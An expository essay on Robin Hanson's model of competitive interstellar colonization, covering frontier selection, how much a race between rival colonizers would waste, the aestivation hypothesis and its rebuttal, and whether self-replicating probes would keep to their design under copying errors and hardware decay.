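The omission that most troubled Hanson in 1998 was a second, slower wave of colonists. They would have different preferences from the fastest colonists and could follow them, living on the slow-burning resources. They might come from the same origin or from earlier colonists whose values had changed. Hanson points out that if the second wave moves at less than 79% of the speed of the first, it will have covered less than half the volume, because 0.79³ is about 0.49. The quiet region between the two waves would then be larger than the resettled one. At 95% of the first wave's speed, the second would have covered 86% of the volume, leaving only a thin quiet shell.

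Hanson lists other gaps in the model. It barely deals with clumps of dust or stars, agreements between colonies, or disasters that strike a whole region at once. It also breaks down behind the frontier when the loss rate per light year is exactly constant. A probe there would always do better to fly on than to land in a crowded area, so none would ever land. The worked example assumes a constant loss rate, which does no harm at the leading edge but makes the example a poor guide to probes behind it.

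By 2008, Hanson had decided that a few colonists would probably stay behind, and that they would change the outcome completely. If a launch leaves a little unused, whoever remains might give up the race and develop the site. The whole region soon fills up if this happens at every site, and takes only a bit longer if it happens at a few, because those few can send probes back to the abandoned sites around them.

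The frontier selects only weakly against leaving resources behind. In the example, a lineage that leaves 1% of its resources at every stop must stay about one day longer each time to launch the same number of probes. After a thousand hops, which would take it across the Milky Way in about 114,000 years, it would be less than three years behind. A lineage that left half of its resources at every stop would be about 195 years behind. Selection over a thousand hops might well remove the second lineage from the frontier, but it would be much less likely to remove the first, because random differences in flight times could easily hide a delay of one day per hop.

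The people who fill the region could therefore have almost any values. Hanson expects the first colonists at a site to be able to repel later invaders indefinitely, so the region's long-run population would depend on which frontier colonists happened to leave people behind and what those people wanted. But laggards who want a site arrive soon after the frontier passes, when the colony there is still young and has just sent away most of its resources, so it may be too weak to repel them.

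Wei Dai had raised a related doubt in an online discussion of Hanson's first draft. If large regions compete, each might concentrate its resources on its borders, where the pressure for speed applies, and leave its interior mostly untouched. Hanson replied in March 1998 that he doubted the interior would stay untouched for very long, but that someone would have to build a model to find out.

### What selection needs

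In a 2008 chapter, Hanson says that selection requires descendants that resemble their ancestors, enough generations, and enough variation. Hanson and colleagues add that individual motives are mostly irrelevant. A lineage may race outward because it has locust-like values, or because it hopes to use the stars for something else later, a possibility Carl Shulman raised in reply to Hanson.

Biologists have observed the same process in animals, and they call it spatial sorting. At the edge of a spreading population, the individuals that travel farthest end up together and breed with each other, so their offspring tend to travel far too. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, tested this with bean beetles spreading through identical artificial landscapes, and disrupted the sorting in some of the invasions. After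 ten generations, the populations with sorting intact had spread 8.9% farther than the others, and their progress was 41 times as variable.

A much larger effect has appeared in the wild. Cane toads at the invasion front evolved longer limbs and greater endurance, and the invasion sped up about fourfold, according to the review *Living on the Edge*. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* describes selection at such fronts for both rapid movement and rapid population growth, which Hanson's frontier condition combines.

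These cases support the mechanism, but they begin with animals that already vary and pass their differences on. The improvements are also far smaller than Hanson's argument requires, since his colonists end up close to the fastest strategy that physics allows. The beetle results also show that separate expansions under the same selection pressure can progress very differently, at least over ten generations.

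Probes need not vary in the same way. A government could send out identical machines with orders to prevent any departure from the design, and selection would then have no variation to act on unless copying errors introduced some. Hanson thinks such control would have to begin when interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can overrun a faction that leaves without permission by sending richer and more advanced craft after it. Once growth slows and technology stops improving, the faction becomes harder to catch every year as it gets farther away, and if enough varied colonists left fast enough, no one could catch them.

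*Against the Empire* (2008) uses Hanson's prediction to argue against expansion. Because people could foresee this outcome so early in their development, it calls the scenario "almost a reductio ad absurdum for expansionism" and treats avoiding it as imperative. But foreseeing the outcome prevents it only if every group capable of launching acts to avoid it, and Hanson's argument still holds if a few don't. Hanson himself claimed only that his full set of assumptions had at least a 5% chance of describing at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

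### One hop or a thousand?

Having enough generations may be the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose one colony in a million belongs to a faster type, which founds 10% more successful colonies per hop than the others. It would become as common as the rest after about 145 hops. At 100 light years each, those hops would span less than a sixth of the Milky Way's width. After two hops, however, the type would make up only 1.2 colonies in a million. Even if it founded ten times as many colonies per hop as the others, it would make up only about one in 10,000 by then.

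Armstrong and Sandberg, whose probes fly straight to their targets and need only two or three generations, make this objection. They argue that Hanson models colonization on human exploration of the Earth, with its short trips between settlements. In their view, a plan with few generations gives a civilization little opportunity to drift toward wasteful expansion and is easier to control centrally.

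Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes instead that no probe can travel a million light years quickly and reliably in one voyage, so the fastest way to cover a great distance is to stop often. The disagreement is over how long a probe can survive in flight, which strongly affects the best hop length under the frontier condition. In the worked example, the best stay is always 2.7 years, and the best hop is always ten times the average distance a probe travels before something destroys it. If that distance is 10 light years, the best hop is 100 light years and crossing the Milky Way takes a thousand hops. If it is 10,000 light years, one hop is enough.

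Hanson's result about probe durability works against the rest of his argument here. Because frontier colonists would give up so much for more durable probes, their hops should become longer over time, and selection would have fewer generations to act on. Only a limit on how durable a probe can be would stop this.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that, even at their worst-case loss rate, a probe travelling between galaxies at 0.99c would cover about 4 billion light years on average before a fatal collision with dust. Matter is so much denser inside a galaxy that they doubt whether a launch to the whole universe could start directly from the Sun, and they suggest a few staging points some thousands of light years outside the Milky Way. Short hops, and some selection, are therefore more likely within galaxies than between them.

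Stops to recover the speed lost to cosmic expansion would add generations too, but only a few. A probe that stopped once every billion years would make about 30 stops in the time light needs to reach half of the reachable galaxies. In the example with a 10% advantage, the faster type would by then have grown from one in a million colonies to about 17 in a million.

Speed is still an advantage in a race with so few hops, because the fastest probes of the first generation win the most targets. But this selects among the groups that exist when the race begins, with whatever values they already hold. Thirty hops are too few for selection to replace those values with locust-like ones, unless locust-like groups are far more successful or were common among the launchers from the start.

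## How much would a race waste?

Rivals with ordinary values might still burn much of what they were racing for. The colonies in Hanson's frontier model turn everything they grow into probes and lose nearly all of them. But the model's results would be the same whether the colonies burned nine tenths of everything in their path or less than a millionth. The share burned depends mainly on how quickly a colony can turn matter into probes and how much a group gains by sending more probes than its rival.

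### What a passing colony can use up

Each site has only one frontier colony, which burns part of the site's resources and moves on. So even after a thousand hops, the wave has burned no larger a share of the region's resources than the average colony burns at its own site.

The easiest material to use is solid matter such as asteroids, and there is little of it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated the resources in a region the size of a supercluster, a large group of galaxy clusters. For every kilogram of planets, asteroids and other solid matter, they count about 700 kilograms of stars and 12,000 kilograms of gas between the galaxies. Colonists who turned every planet and asteroid into probes would use up only about 0.14% as much mass as the stars contain. (Anyone who valued the planets themselves, as homes or as untouched worlds,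 would of course lose far more.)

The loss of starlight would be even smaller. A star like the Sun radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its ten-billion-year life, according to Sandberg and colleagues. A colony that captured all of its star's light for ten years before moving on would use a billionth of the star's lifetime output. Collecting all the light from every star in the Milky Way for 100,000 years, roughly the time needed to cross the galaxy, would use one part in 100,000 of their lifetime output, equivalent to less than one part in 100 million of their mass. Even these figures overstate the loss, because stars shine whether or not anyone collects their light.

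The answer would change if colonists could turn a star's whole mass into energy within a few years. One suggestion is to feed matter to very small black holes, which physicists expect to radiate their mass away. Nobody knows how to do this. If it worked fast enough, a colony could burn its entire star between landing and launch, and the waste would depend on whether the extra energy brought any worthwhile benefit.

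### The price of speed

More energy buys more speed, but at a rapidly rising price. With perfect conversion of mass into energy, each kilogram launched uses up γ kilograms in all, and with an ideal braking rocket, each kilogram that lands needs γ(1 + v/c) kilograms at launch. The mass used up for each kilogram landed is therefore

K = γ × γ(1 + v/c) = 1/(1 − v/c).

A probe sent to a target L light years away arrives L/(K − 1) years after a light signal sent at the same moment. The table gives this delay for a target 100,000 light years away. Launch energy is per kilogram of probe, expressed as a multiple of the energy in a kilogram of mass.

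| Speed | Launch energy | Mass used per kilogram landed | Flight time (years) | Time saved over the row above (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 10 kg | 111,110 | – |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 100 kg | 101,010 | 10,100 |
| 0.999c | 21 | 1,000 kg | 100,100 | 910 |
| 0.9999c | 70 | 10,000 kg | 100,010 | 90 |

Each extra nine costs ten times as much as the one before and saves about a tenth as much time.

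Diminishing returns alone would not end a race. If a lead of one hour secured a galaxy, two equal rivals would each have a reason to keep using energy to add another nine to their probes' speed, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99% of light speed, until they ran out. In practice they would stop sooner, because a lead of hours or even weeks probably secures very little if the rivals can fight, and because probes reach physical speed limits long before their launchers run out of energy.

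K is about 290 kilograms at γ = 12, the heat limit for a one-metre cube, and 18 tonnes at γ = 96, the heat limit for a thin rod. Landing a 30-gram copying machine at γ = 96 would use up about 550 kilograms. Landing one at each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe would use slightly less than the mass of the Earth, and landing 500-tonne machines instead would use about 46 Suns. These totals assume a perfect engine and leave out shielding and spares, but using a million times as much would still take only a tiny fraction of the 10²² stars.

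Sandberg reached the same conclusion with other numbers. At γ = 3.7, or 0.96c, the mass of one solar system is enough to launch 54 quadrillion tonnes of probes toward each of ten billion stars in a galaxy, or 54,000 tonnes toward each of all 10²² stars. (Sandberg gives a tenth of the second figure, but the stated formula yields 54,000.) If the probes had to carry ideal braking fuel, about 7,400 of the 54,000 tonnes would land at each star, enough for 14 of the 500-tonne machines.

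Extreme speeds do not change the result much, because the radius a group must harvest grows slowly with γ. Launching a solar system's mass of probes at γ = 100 million would take only the resources within about 1,800 light years, which is roughly 100 million solar systems' worth, or one star in every 100 trillion within reach. Sandberg concluded that the resources used for speed are very small compared with those in the space the probes can reach.

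### Sending more probes

Large numbers of probes, however, could use up any amount of resources, because a group can always build another one. Sandberg notes this but sees only two good reasons for sending so many.

One reason to send more than one probe is that some may be lost on the way, but a few hundred are enough to cover the losses. In the worst case, with probes travelling to the most distant galaxies at 0.99c, only one in 31 survives. Sending 140 then gives a 99% chance that at least one arrives, and sending 280 gives a 99.99% chance.

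The other reason to send more probes is to beat a rival whose probes are equally fast. Each extra probe then raises the chance of arriving first, no matter how many have already been sent.

A toy model from an online discussion in 2026 shows what this could cost. Two groups each own half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Group A burns an amount a of its own half and group B burns b. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it burned, so A ends up with

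(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

A does best when burning slightly more would win exactly the extra amount burned, which happens when b/(a + b)² = 1. The groups are alike, so a = b = 0.25. Each group burns half of what it owned, gets half of the second galaxy, and finishes with 0.75. If they had divided the galaxy without a contest, each would have had 1, so together they burn a quarter of what they could have had.

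Neither group can escape the race by burning less on its own. If B burned only 0.05, A would do best to burn about 0.17, which would win it 78% of the second galaxy.

### How strongly extra effort pays

The toy model is a case of what economists call a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how much people spend on lobbying for a favour that only one of them can get. In the general version, n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and a rival that spends x wins with probability

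x^r / (the sum of everyone's x^r).

The exponent r measures how strongly extra effort raises the chance of winning. If r = 0, effort makes no difference. If r = 1, the contest is a lottery, and a group that doubles its spending doubles its odds against each rival. Balancing the gain from a little more effort against its cost gives a spending of rV(n − 1)/n² for each rival, so together they burn

rV(n − 1)/n.

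With two rivals and r = 1 this is half the prize, as in the toy model.

| r | Effect of doubling your effort on your odds | Share of the prize burned by 2 rivals | Share of the prize burned by 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 times | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 4 times | 100% | 100% |

The formula holds only while r is no more than n/(n − 1), since above that the rivals would spend more than they could expect to win. With ten rivals and r = 2, two compete and together waste the prize's full value, while the other eight stay out. With two rivals and r above 2, each must choose its effort at random, and on average they still waste the prize's full value.

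The amount wasted therefore depends almost entirely on r, which nobody has measured for a race between probes. It would be near zero for a target that one group reaches decades before the other, because the latecomer would gain little from sending twice as many probes to a system that already has a swarm and weapons. It is 1 when equally fast probes arrive in random order and that order determines who owns the target.

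If the rivals land at about the same time and fight, r could be higher still. The engineer Frederick Lanchester calculated that when every unit on each side can fire at every enemy unit, a force's fighting strength grows as the square of its numbers. If battles over newly reached systems followed this rule, r would be about 2, and the rivals might burn as much as the system was worth. But numbers might matter much less in a battle between machines scattered over thousands of asteroids, where each side first has to find its targets.

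Effort could also become pointless if the rivals divide a galaxy by spreading inward from opposite edges. Once a rival has enough probes to reach every star, more probes would move the border only if they could win battles along it.

### When the prize is much bigger than the purse

The toy model gives each group half a galaxy to spend, but at the start of a race the rivals would own at most a solar system. Suppose two groups with equal resources compete with r = 1. If the prize is more than twice what they own together, each would like to spend more than it has, so both spend everything.

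| Size of the prize compared with what the rivals own together | Share of everything burned |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 17% |
| Equal | 25% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |
| A million times as large | 0.0001% |

The waste is never more than a third. For two groups that share one solar system and race for the ten billion stars of a galaxy, it is at most one part in ten billion, even if they burn everything they own. A single large launch can ruin the home system, but it wastes very little of the universe's resources.

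Larger losses require a series of contests in which each conquest supplies the resources for the next. If probes cannot cross the reachable universe in one flight, colonies along the way will have their own unclaimed targets to fight over, and far more resources to burn than the first launchers had. If every round of expansion doubles the radius of the settled region and the rivals burn all they own each time, the region's volume grows eightfold per round, so the part they burned is always one eighth of the new total, or 12.5%. If each round instead adds only 10% to the radius, the prize is small compared with what the rivals already own. They then burn half the value of each new shell, and in the long run half of everything.

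So the length of a hop affects waste as well as selection. Many short contests between equally strong rivals would waste much more than a few long ones, assuming colonies can use up their stars before the next round begins. A colony that waited a thousand years to gather starlight would collect less than a ten-billionth of its star's mass as energy, and its probes would land a thousand years after those of a rival that hadn't waited. Unless colonists can convert stars to energy very quickly, they would use mostly solid matter and a few years of starlight in each round, and the losses would be close to the small figures for a passing colony.

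Participants in the 2026 discussion disagreed about whether Hanson's warning still holds. One thought that rivals who never negotiated would burn only a small fraction of the resources, because they could send a huge number of probes at nearly top speed using very little. The person who proposed the toy model first argued that racing for speed would consume almost everything, then conceded that this argument was inconclusive and relied instead on the numbers of colony ships and warships. A third had once believed that Hanson was probably right, but after looking into the question over the previous year put the chance that an uncoordinated race would squander most of a galaxy's resources at about 30%. This person's reasons were that returns to speed diminish, fast probes need extra shielding, a star is hard to use up quickly, and one or two hops are probably enough to reach every star in a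 galaxy. They added that fights over each new system might still make the race wasteful, and thought there were no strong arguments either way.

The speed calculations support the sceptics, because a race of pure speed can account for very little of that 30%. Most of it has to come from wars in which numbers count heavily, fought by colonies that can consume their stars in years. Both conditions are possible, but neither follows from the rule that the first to arrive owns the target.

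### Using the winnings too early

A group could also waste its share after winning it, by using it too early. Sandberg and colleagues argue that energy becomes far more valuable as the universe cools. To explain why we see no aliens, they suggest that advanced civilizations have claimed their territory and are now aestivating, or sleeping through the hot season, until it gets colder.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that it could run each step backwards, but it still has to erase errors. In the long run, the coldest natural place to put the heat is the radiation left over from the Big Bang. It is now at about 3 kelvin and will cool to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in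 some 1.4 trillion years, then stop cooling.

By this reasoning, a joule saved until then would erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used today. The mass of the Earth, used late, would power more computation than the whole observable universe would if burned now. Sandberg and colleagues expect nearly any goal, from happy minds to new knowledge, to depend on processing information, so the gain would extend beyond ordinary computing.

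They also give reasons to expect a smaller gain in practice. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the background should reach in around 270 billion years, errors would come mainly from quantum effects that further cooling does not reduce. Waiting only until then would bring a gain of about 300 million times instead of 10³⁰. A working civilization also heats itself, so it does better to work slowly. In their model, the number of erasures a fixed store of energy allows is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the power used, so a group that uses its energy at a sixteenth of the rate gets twice as much computation from it.

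If this is right, how a race ends matters far more than how much fuel it burns. Burning 1% of the resources on probes loses 1% of their value, however late the owners plan to use the rest, while using all of them immediately loses nearly everything. Rivalry could push owners to do that, because a group that fears conquest has a reason to use its resources while it still has them.

Even a very small fear of losing its store would be enough to make a group use it early. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is equivalent to growth of about one part in 20 billion each year. A group whose yearly chance of losing its store is greater than that would do better, on these assumptions, to use everything now. Sandberg warned of this kind of loss in 2018, writing that early conflicts, or incentives to use resources before the late eras, could be hugely wasteful even though settlement itself takes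 few resources.

The same argument weakens the motive for racing. A group that kept a single supercluster safe and waited would get far more computation than a group that seized everything in reach and used it at once. So patient groups could be satisfied with much less territory, though Sandberg and colleagues point out that staying home is risky if more expansive civilizations are around.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

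In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that the physics behind the figure of 10³⁰ has a serious flaw. They say the aestivation paper treats the cosmic background as the only place to put unwanted heat, when today's universe has many others. Charles Bennett is a physicist who helped work out the theory of reversible computing, and Hanson is the economist who wrote the frontier model.

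A computer needs negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder, to erase bits. A hot object beside a cold one has some, and so does a cloud of unburned hydrogen. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky.

Suppose a civilization owns two stores of matter, one hot and one cold. A perfect heat engine running between them can power a computer as it erases its memory and moves the disorder into the colder store. This can continue until the two stores reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far the stores were from equilibrium with each other at the start. The process doesn't use the background radiation, so waiting would not let the civilization erase more bits.

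Waiting becomes worthwhile only when the owner has evened out every difference inside its own matter and has nothing left to exploit except the contrast with the sky. For a store of matter at temperature T_R and a sky at temperature T, the number of bits it can still erase is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T).

For matter at 300 kelvin, this is about 94 when the sky is at 3 kelvin and about 992 when the sky has cooled to 0.3 kelvin, so waiting yields more than ten times as much. An impatient owner that let its matter cool along with the sky, using each small temperature difference as it appeared, would get almost nothing after the first round.

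An owner with some spare matter could put off even that stage by building a large insulated box, trapping some of the present background radiation in it, and using the box as one more store. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to wait while any matter it can reach is still uncontrolled or unused. They add that the conclusion applies beyond computing, for example to a civilization that only wants to rearrange galaxies as works of art.

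Their model is deliberately simple and ignores how an expanding universe dilutes its radiation. They acknowledge that a finite supply of photons could invalidate both the original argument and their reply. But the central point looks right for today's universe, which has hot stars, cold space and plenty of unfused hydrogen. The warning that early use could lose a factor of 10³⁰ depends on the aestivation paper, so it needs the same correction.

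Haste would still waste energy. A real computer loses energy to a kind of friction, and Bennett and colleagues note that the loss per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. A group that ran its computers ten times as fast because it expected an attack would lose ten times as much energy to friction for the same work. It might also dump its heat into open space, where nobody could ever recover it. Bennett and colleagues compare this to eating the seed corn. The energy that probes use for braking would also be lost for good.

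The correction also gives groups more reason to race. If the sky is cooling, even lukewarm, inert matter will later be useful as a store of heat, so it is worth owning now. Bennett and colleagues call this an additional incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible. In a Tullock contest, equal rivals put in effort in proportion to the value of the prize, so they would use more fuel and ships, and fight more, over a more valuable universe.

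### Dividing a galaxy

Very large black holes could make dividing territory wasteful in itself. They are colder than the cosmic background radiation, so they are good places to put heat, and Sandberg and colleagues mention them in a footnote as an alternative to waiting. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin. Sending heat into one today would allow some 40 quadrillion times as many bit erasures per joule as sending it into the background.

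A black hole's capacity for entropy grows as the square of its mass. If two groups split a galaxy's matter evenly and each built a black hole, their combined capacity would be half that of a single hole made from all the matter. With ten equal groups, it would be a tenth. If the owners want computation, even a peaceful partition could waste more than all the fuel in the price-of-speed table.

The loss comes from dividing up matter that somebody could have gathered in one place. Cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies apart, so nobody could gather them all. Rivals who each took whole galaxies, or whole groups of galaxies, would therefore lose much less than rivals who split each one between them.

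## Do self-copying probes stay true to their design?

A group may plan to use its galaxies slowly and peacefully, but the probes that carry out the plan may be hundreds of generations removed from the ones it launched. A copying error, such as a flipped bit, can change the blueprint. Worn tools make slightly worse tools, so the hardware can decay while the blueprint stays perfect. Even if the blueprint and hardware are sound, machines that learn from experience, or colonists who settle at a target, may adopt different goals.

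Selection at the frontier needs some of this variation, but if copying were bad enough, a lineage would break down before it got far.

### When faulty copies take over

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a message a self-copying molecule can preserve. Suppose a blueprint has L units, such as bits or genetic letters, and each copying gets any one unit wrong with probability p. The chance that a copy has no errors is (1 − p)^L. Suppose also that an accurate copy leaves σ times as many offspring as a faulty one, and that later errors never happen to repair earlier ones. Accurate copies last only if

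σ(1 − p)^L > 1.

When p is small, this is nearly the same as

L < (ln σ)/p.

This limit is Eigen's error threshold. Beyond it, faulty copies swamp the accurate ones because, although each accurate copy still leaves more offspring than a faulty one, too few of those offspring are accurate.

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, give a more general condition. If the accurate type has w₁ offspring, a fraction μ₁ of them faulty, and the faulty type has w₂ offspring, a fraction μ₂ of which die, the accurate type disappears when

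w₁(1 − μ₁) < w₂(1 − μ₂).

Suppose an accurate type of probe makes three copies, half of them accurate on average, while a faulty type makes two, 80% of them true to its own type. The accurate type then has 1.5 successors of its own type and the faulty type has 1.6. Both populations grow, but the accurate share shrinks towards zero. Bull and colleagues call this an error catastrophe and distinguish it from extinction, in which no type can replace itself. In a race, extinction would leave targets empty for a rival, but after an error catastrophe they would be occupied by probes that work badly or have different aims.

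If every error is fatal, Eigen's formula gives the condition for survival, with σ as the number of offspring. In *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024) simulated populations of 1,000 organisms with two offspring each and a 1% error rate per unit. The formula gives a maximum genome length of about 69 units, and a population with genomes of exactly 69 units slowly died out.

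A probe's blueprint would be much longer. If it had 10¹⁸ bits, and accurate probes founded 1% more colonies than faulty ones, the copying error rate would have to stay below about one in every 10²⁰ bits.

That figure is too strict if many errors do no harm. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) discusses how high an error rate two RNA enzymes can tolerate. If any change to the sequence counts as an error, the limits are 3.3% and 4.2% per letter. If only changes to the molecule's folded shape count, the limits rise to 5.3% and 14.4%.

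Computer code tolerates copying errors less well. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote out programs that built new copies of the models. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 programs were exact copies, and all the others failed. One saved the new model under the wrong file name. At that rate, each model must make about 1.4 attempts on average to keep the population from shrinking. The researchers then added comments, which the computer copies with the code but never runs. An error in one comment did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

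The effect of an error also depends on its kind. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024), a design for a self-copying mechanism, predicts that a flipped bit would have little effect but a missing or extra bit would have a profound one.

### Faults that need no change in the blueprint

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) argues that decaying hardware could stop every lineage of probes. Kowald, who studies ageing, starts from ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins; otherwise the error rate settles at a stable level, as it does in living cells.

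In Kowald's toy model, a probe of generation n works at a fraction S = qⁿ of its original quality, and building the next one takes

T = k/(S − 0.1) years.

He sets q at 0.95, so each copy has 5% less function than its parent, and chooses k so that the first copying takes 500 years. Copying becomes impossible when quality falls to 10%, which happens after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart and probes travelling at 0.01c, the lineage covers its first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. It never gets beyond 225 light years. Without the decay, it would reach that distance in 45,000 years.

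The model assumes that quality always falls, so it cannot show whether a real probe's quality would. In a hypothetical case, suppose each copying puts a new fault in 0.1% of a probe's parts, and each old fault causes an average of b faults in the next generation. If machines catch and replace half of the bad parts, b is 0.5 and the faulty share never exceeds 0.2%. If b is 1.1, the faulty share reaches 72% after 45 generations.

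Measuring against an outside standard keeps b below 1. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, answers Kowald by pointing to precision measurement and calibration. A probe can do both anywhere, because a given kind of atom emits the same wavelengths of light in every galaxy. It can check a new tool against those wavelengths and the blueprint instead of against the old tool.

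Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that never decays, but thinks nobody would want to. Even people who had abolished ageing might live only about a thousand years before an accident killed them, so they would care mostly about nearby stars. Quality checks add time and equipment, so the probe that copies itself fastest would be one whose descendants eventually fail. This reasoning may fit explorers, but it fits racers poorly because they want distant targets by definition. Kowald's argument also has to hold for every civilization, so one patient group would refute it.

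Direct flights would also avoid most of the decay. Even at a 5% loss per generation, a lineage that stopped 30 times while crossing the reachable universe would still work at 21% of its original quality.

But a hop can add many generations of machines even if it adds only one generation of probes. Growing from a 30-gram copier to a billion tonnes of factories takes 45 doublings, as many generations as Kowald's lineage could survive. If each machine made a thousand copies, about five generations would be enough, but each machine would have to last much longer.

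In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) worries about parts that a probe cannot make. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a self-copying factory could produce 90–96% of its own components and import the rest. Marinko points out that the missing few percent are the hardest to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. A lineage that carried a stock of them would end when the stock ran out, however well it copied everything else. In the worked example of frontier selection, where each colony launches about 22,000 probes, that could happen at the first stop.

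Marinko also worries that probes would age in flight, which counts against long hops. The Voyager probes have worked for about 50 years, longer than any other spacecraft. A probe travelling a billion light years at 0.99c would age by about 140 million years. It would have to repair itself using machinery that would also age.

### Probes that feed on other probes

Some astronomers have suggested that copying errors would eventually produce predator probes, which build their copies out of other probes because refined metal is easier to use than rock. If predators destroyed most of the probes in the galaxy, that might explain why we see none.

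Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. He placed 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the Milky Way and linked them into a network. In the basic version, the numbers of prey R and predators P at each star, in thousands, follow

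dR/dt = 0.6R(1 − R/20) − 1.333RP

dP/dt = PR − P,

with time in millions of years and small extra terms for travel between stars. Without predators, each star would support 20,000 prey. With them, the numbers swing up and down roughly every 9 million years and then settle where both equations equal zero, at 1,000 prey and about 430 predators per star.

Predators remove 95% of the prey, but about 500,000 remain across the 500 stars. When Forgan varied growth rates, resources and travel between stars, the oscillations continued in some runs, but large numbers of prey always survived. He calls the predator explanation "weak at best". Predators that bred ten times as fast on the same prey would still leave 100 prey at each star. The model starts with predators already present, so it does not estimate how likely copying errors are to create them. It also assumes that raw materials never run out.

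Probes that mutate into predators of other probes are even less of a threat to the frontier. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), Wiley points out that a mutant predator starts somewhere behind the leading probes and has the same top speed. It might catch some of them if it copied itself less often, but only in one direction. A predator that needs other probes for material also cannot be the first to reach an empty target. It could do more damage behind the frontier, where young colonies have refined materials and few defences.

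### Comparing copies

Probes can defend against copying errors much better than early life could. Suppose a probe stores k copies of its blueprint, and each bit of each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Comparing the copies reveals an error unless every copy is wrong at the same place, which has a probability of (10⁻⁶)^k for each bit. The table applies this to a blueprint of 10¹⁸ bits.

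| Copies compared | Chance that a given bit is wrong in all of them | Unnoticed errors expected per blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 trillion |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² | 1 million |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 |
| 5 | 10⁻³⁰ | 1 in a trillion |
| 7 | 10⁻⁴² | 1 in 10²⁴ |

With seven copies, a wave of probes that made one blueprint for each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe would have about a 1% chance of ever passing on an unnoticed error.

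Correcting an error is harder than noticing it. If the probe accepts whatever most of the seven copies agree on, it gets a bit wrong whenever four or more copies are wrong. This would happen in about one blueprint in 29,000. A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, can catch those cases because it almost always changes if the file does. A damaged file has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of matching a 256-bit checksum by accident. Carl Shulman writes on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium that he expects such methods to make mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in life on Earth.

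If the frontier passes through many generations, the checks on copying have to be good enough that a faster type probably never appears, because a rarer one still catches up, only later. In the earlier example, a faster type that starts as one colony in a million catches up after 145 hops. Making it a million times rarer only doubles that to 290 hops.

The calculation also depends on the copies failing independently. A burst of radiation could damage all of them, and a faulty comparison circuit could approve a bad copy. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) argues that a robust self-copier must correct its own errors instead of relying on a protected environment. The correcting machinery must then also be copied intact.

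In simple cases, mathematicians can calculate how reliable that machinery needs to be. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) analyses a self-reproducing network of artificial neurons that sometimes give the wrong output. Adding redundant copies is guaranteed to make failure exponentially less likely if the neurons' error rate is below a threshold, which is about 2.3% for neurons with up to eight inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover higher error rates.

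### What checking costs in speed

Checks take time, so a lineage that skips them might pull ahead. As an illustration, take the worked example of frontier selection, in which each colony stays 2.7 years and its probes fly at 0.9c. Suppose a careful lineage spends one more year at each stop testing its machines before it launches.

| Hop (light years) | Speed with a 2.7-year stay | Speed with a 3.7-year stay | Slowdown | Years behind after 100,000 light years |
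|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.604c | 0.539c | 11% | 20,000 |
| 100 | 0.879c | 0.871c | 0.9% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.898c | 0.897c | 0.09% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.900c | 0.900c | 0.009% | 10 |

The careful lineage loses one year to checking per hop, whatever the hop's length, so shorter hops add more delay over a given distance. Over a thousand hops of 100 light years each, the hasty lineage gains a thousand-year lead, easily long enough to fortify the targets it reaches.

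Checking the blueprint would probably take less than a year. A reader that handled a trillion bits a second would need 81 days to go through seven copies, and a hundred readers working in parallel would need less than a day. Testing hardware might well take a year, but the colony could keep growing while it tested and use the extra resources to send its probes farther. That would cut the slowdown in the worked example from 0.9% to 0.1%. If dust were 20 times as dangerous, making the best hop 5 light years, it would cut the slowdown from 11% to 1.3%.

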